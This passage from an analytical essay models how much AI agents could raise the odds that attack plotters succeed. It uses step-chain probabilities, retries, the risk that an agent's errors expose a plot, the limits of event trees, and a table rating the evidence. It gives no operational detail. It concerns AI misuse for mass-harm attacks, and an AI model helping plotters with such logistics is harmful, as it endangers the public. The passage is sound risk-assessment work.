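Plotters can also retry some steps. If one supplier doesn't deliver, a plotter can often find another. When a step has an 80% chance of success, at least one of two independent attempts will succeed 96% of the time, so a person who can retry each of the four logistical steps once does slightly better than the agent in the example. An agent would mainly save time on steps like these.

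That time could matter more than the errands. A person with a 5% chance of completing the hands-on step has a 23% chance of completing it at least once in five independent attempts. An agent that freed enough time for four more attempts would therefore increase the chance of success more than fourfold, while better logistics alone would double it. However, someone who lacks a skill often fails repeatedly for the same reason. Few of Active Site's novices completed the core tasks, even with eight weeks to keep trying.

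An agent's own mistakes can expose a plot, which the step-chain model ignores. If the agent multiplies the chance of completing the steps by G, it does more harm than good to the plot once its chance of exposing it exceeds

1 − 1/G.

For an agent that doubles the chance of success, this limit is 50%. It is lower if the plotter is already fairly organised. If the agent raises the chance of completing each of the four steps only from 90% to 95%, G is 1.24 and the limit is 19%. If one message in every 1,000 contained a mistake that gave the plot away, the chance of exposure would reach 19% after little more than 200 messages.

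Simple attacks have few steps for an agent to make easier. If a scheme has three steps that each have an 80% chance of success, and only one is logistical, the agent raises the overall chance of success from 51% to 61%. That is an increase of about a fifth, whereas the chance doubled for the ten-step scheme. But the gain in percentage points is nearly the same, so an agent could still do considerable harm by helping with simple attacks if the attackers needed the help.

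Finally, the step-chain model uses a fixed list of steps, so it cannot represent someone who changes the plan. It is a very simple event tree, which is a branching diagram of what might happen at each stage. The National Academies' *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, a review of a US government model, concluded that event trees alone are insufficient for modelling terrorism. A plotter who cannot get past a hard step may choose an easier attack, and then an agent's help with the original plan makes no difference. An agent might also find a route that avoids the hard step, and the model would then underestimate the agent's effect.

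### Which numbers are guesses

Evidence is best for the parts of the model that agents affect least.

| Input | Best evidence | How good it is |
|---|---|---|
| Chance at a difficult hands-on step | Active Site's laboratory trial | Good, but only for novices in one kind of work |
| Chance at logistical steps without an agent | Comparisons with other crimes | Mostly guesswork |
| How much an agent improves those steps | AI-run businesses, which had no comparison group | Weak |
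| Rate of exposure | Plot datasets and time to arrest | Fair without an agent, unmeasured with one |
| Number of people who would try | A few past cases and expert judgement | Very weak |
| Extra people who would try because of agents | None | A guess |

Multiplying the chances of success across several steps can make weak evidence look stronger than it is. As an illustration, Walsh (2024), in *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI*, treated accuracy scores from OpenAI's trial with GPT-4 as the chances of success at each of five steps. The overall chance rose from 0.5% to 1.7% with AI, more than tripling, even though Walsh describes the trial as finding no statistically significant difference. An average gain of only about 28% per step is enough to produce that result, so small errors in each score could produce it too.

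Wide uncertainty remains even after consulting more experts. Six specialists and five forecasters with strong records reviewed Righetti's model. Their typical range spanned a factor of about ten for the number of people capable of an attack, but about 1,000 for expected deaths, because each further assumption added uncertainty. Righetti rates the evidence on how many people would want to attack as weak, and simply assumed that more capable AI would double the share of less expert people who try.

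Explicit numbers are still useful because other people can check them much more easily than a forecast of "significantly" more harm. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that their models are hard to validate because there are few data on harm that AI has actually caused. But if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and none appears, researchers know that they need to revise it.

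The experts consulted by Murray, Quarks and colleagues disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about chances of success. This disagreement is a serious problem because the number of attackers could grow many times over, while the chance of success cannot exceed 100%.
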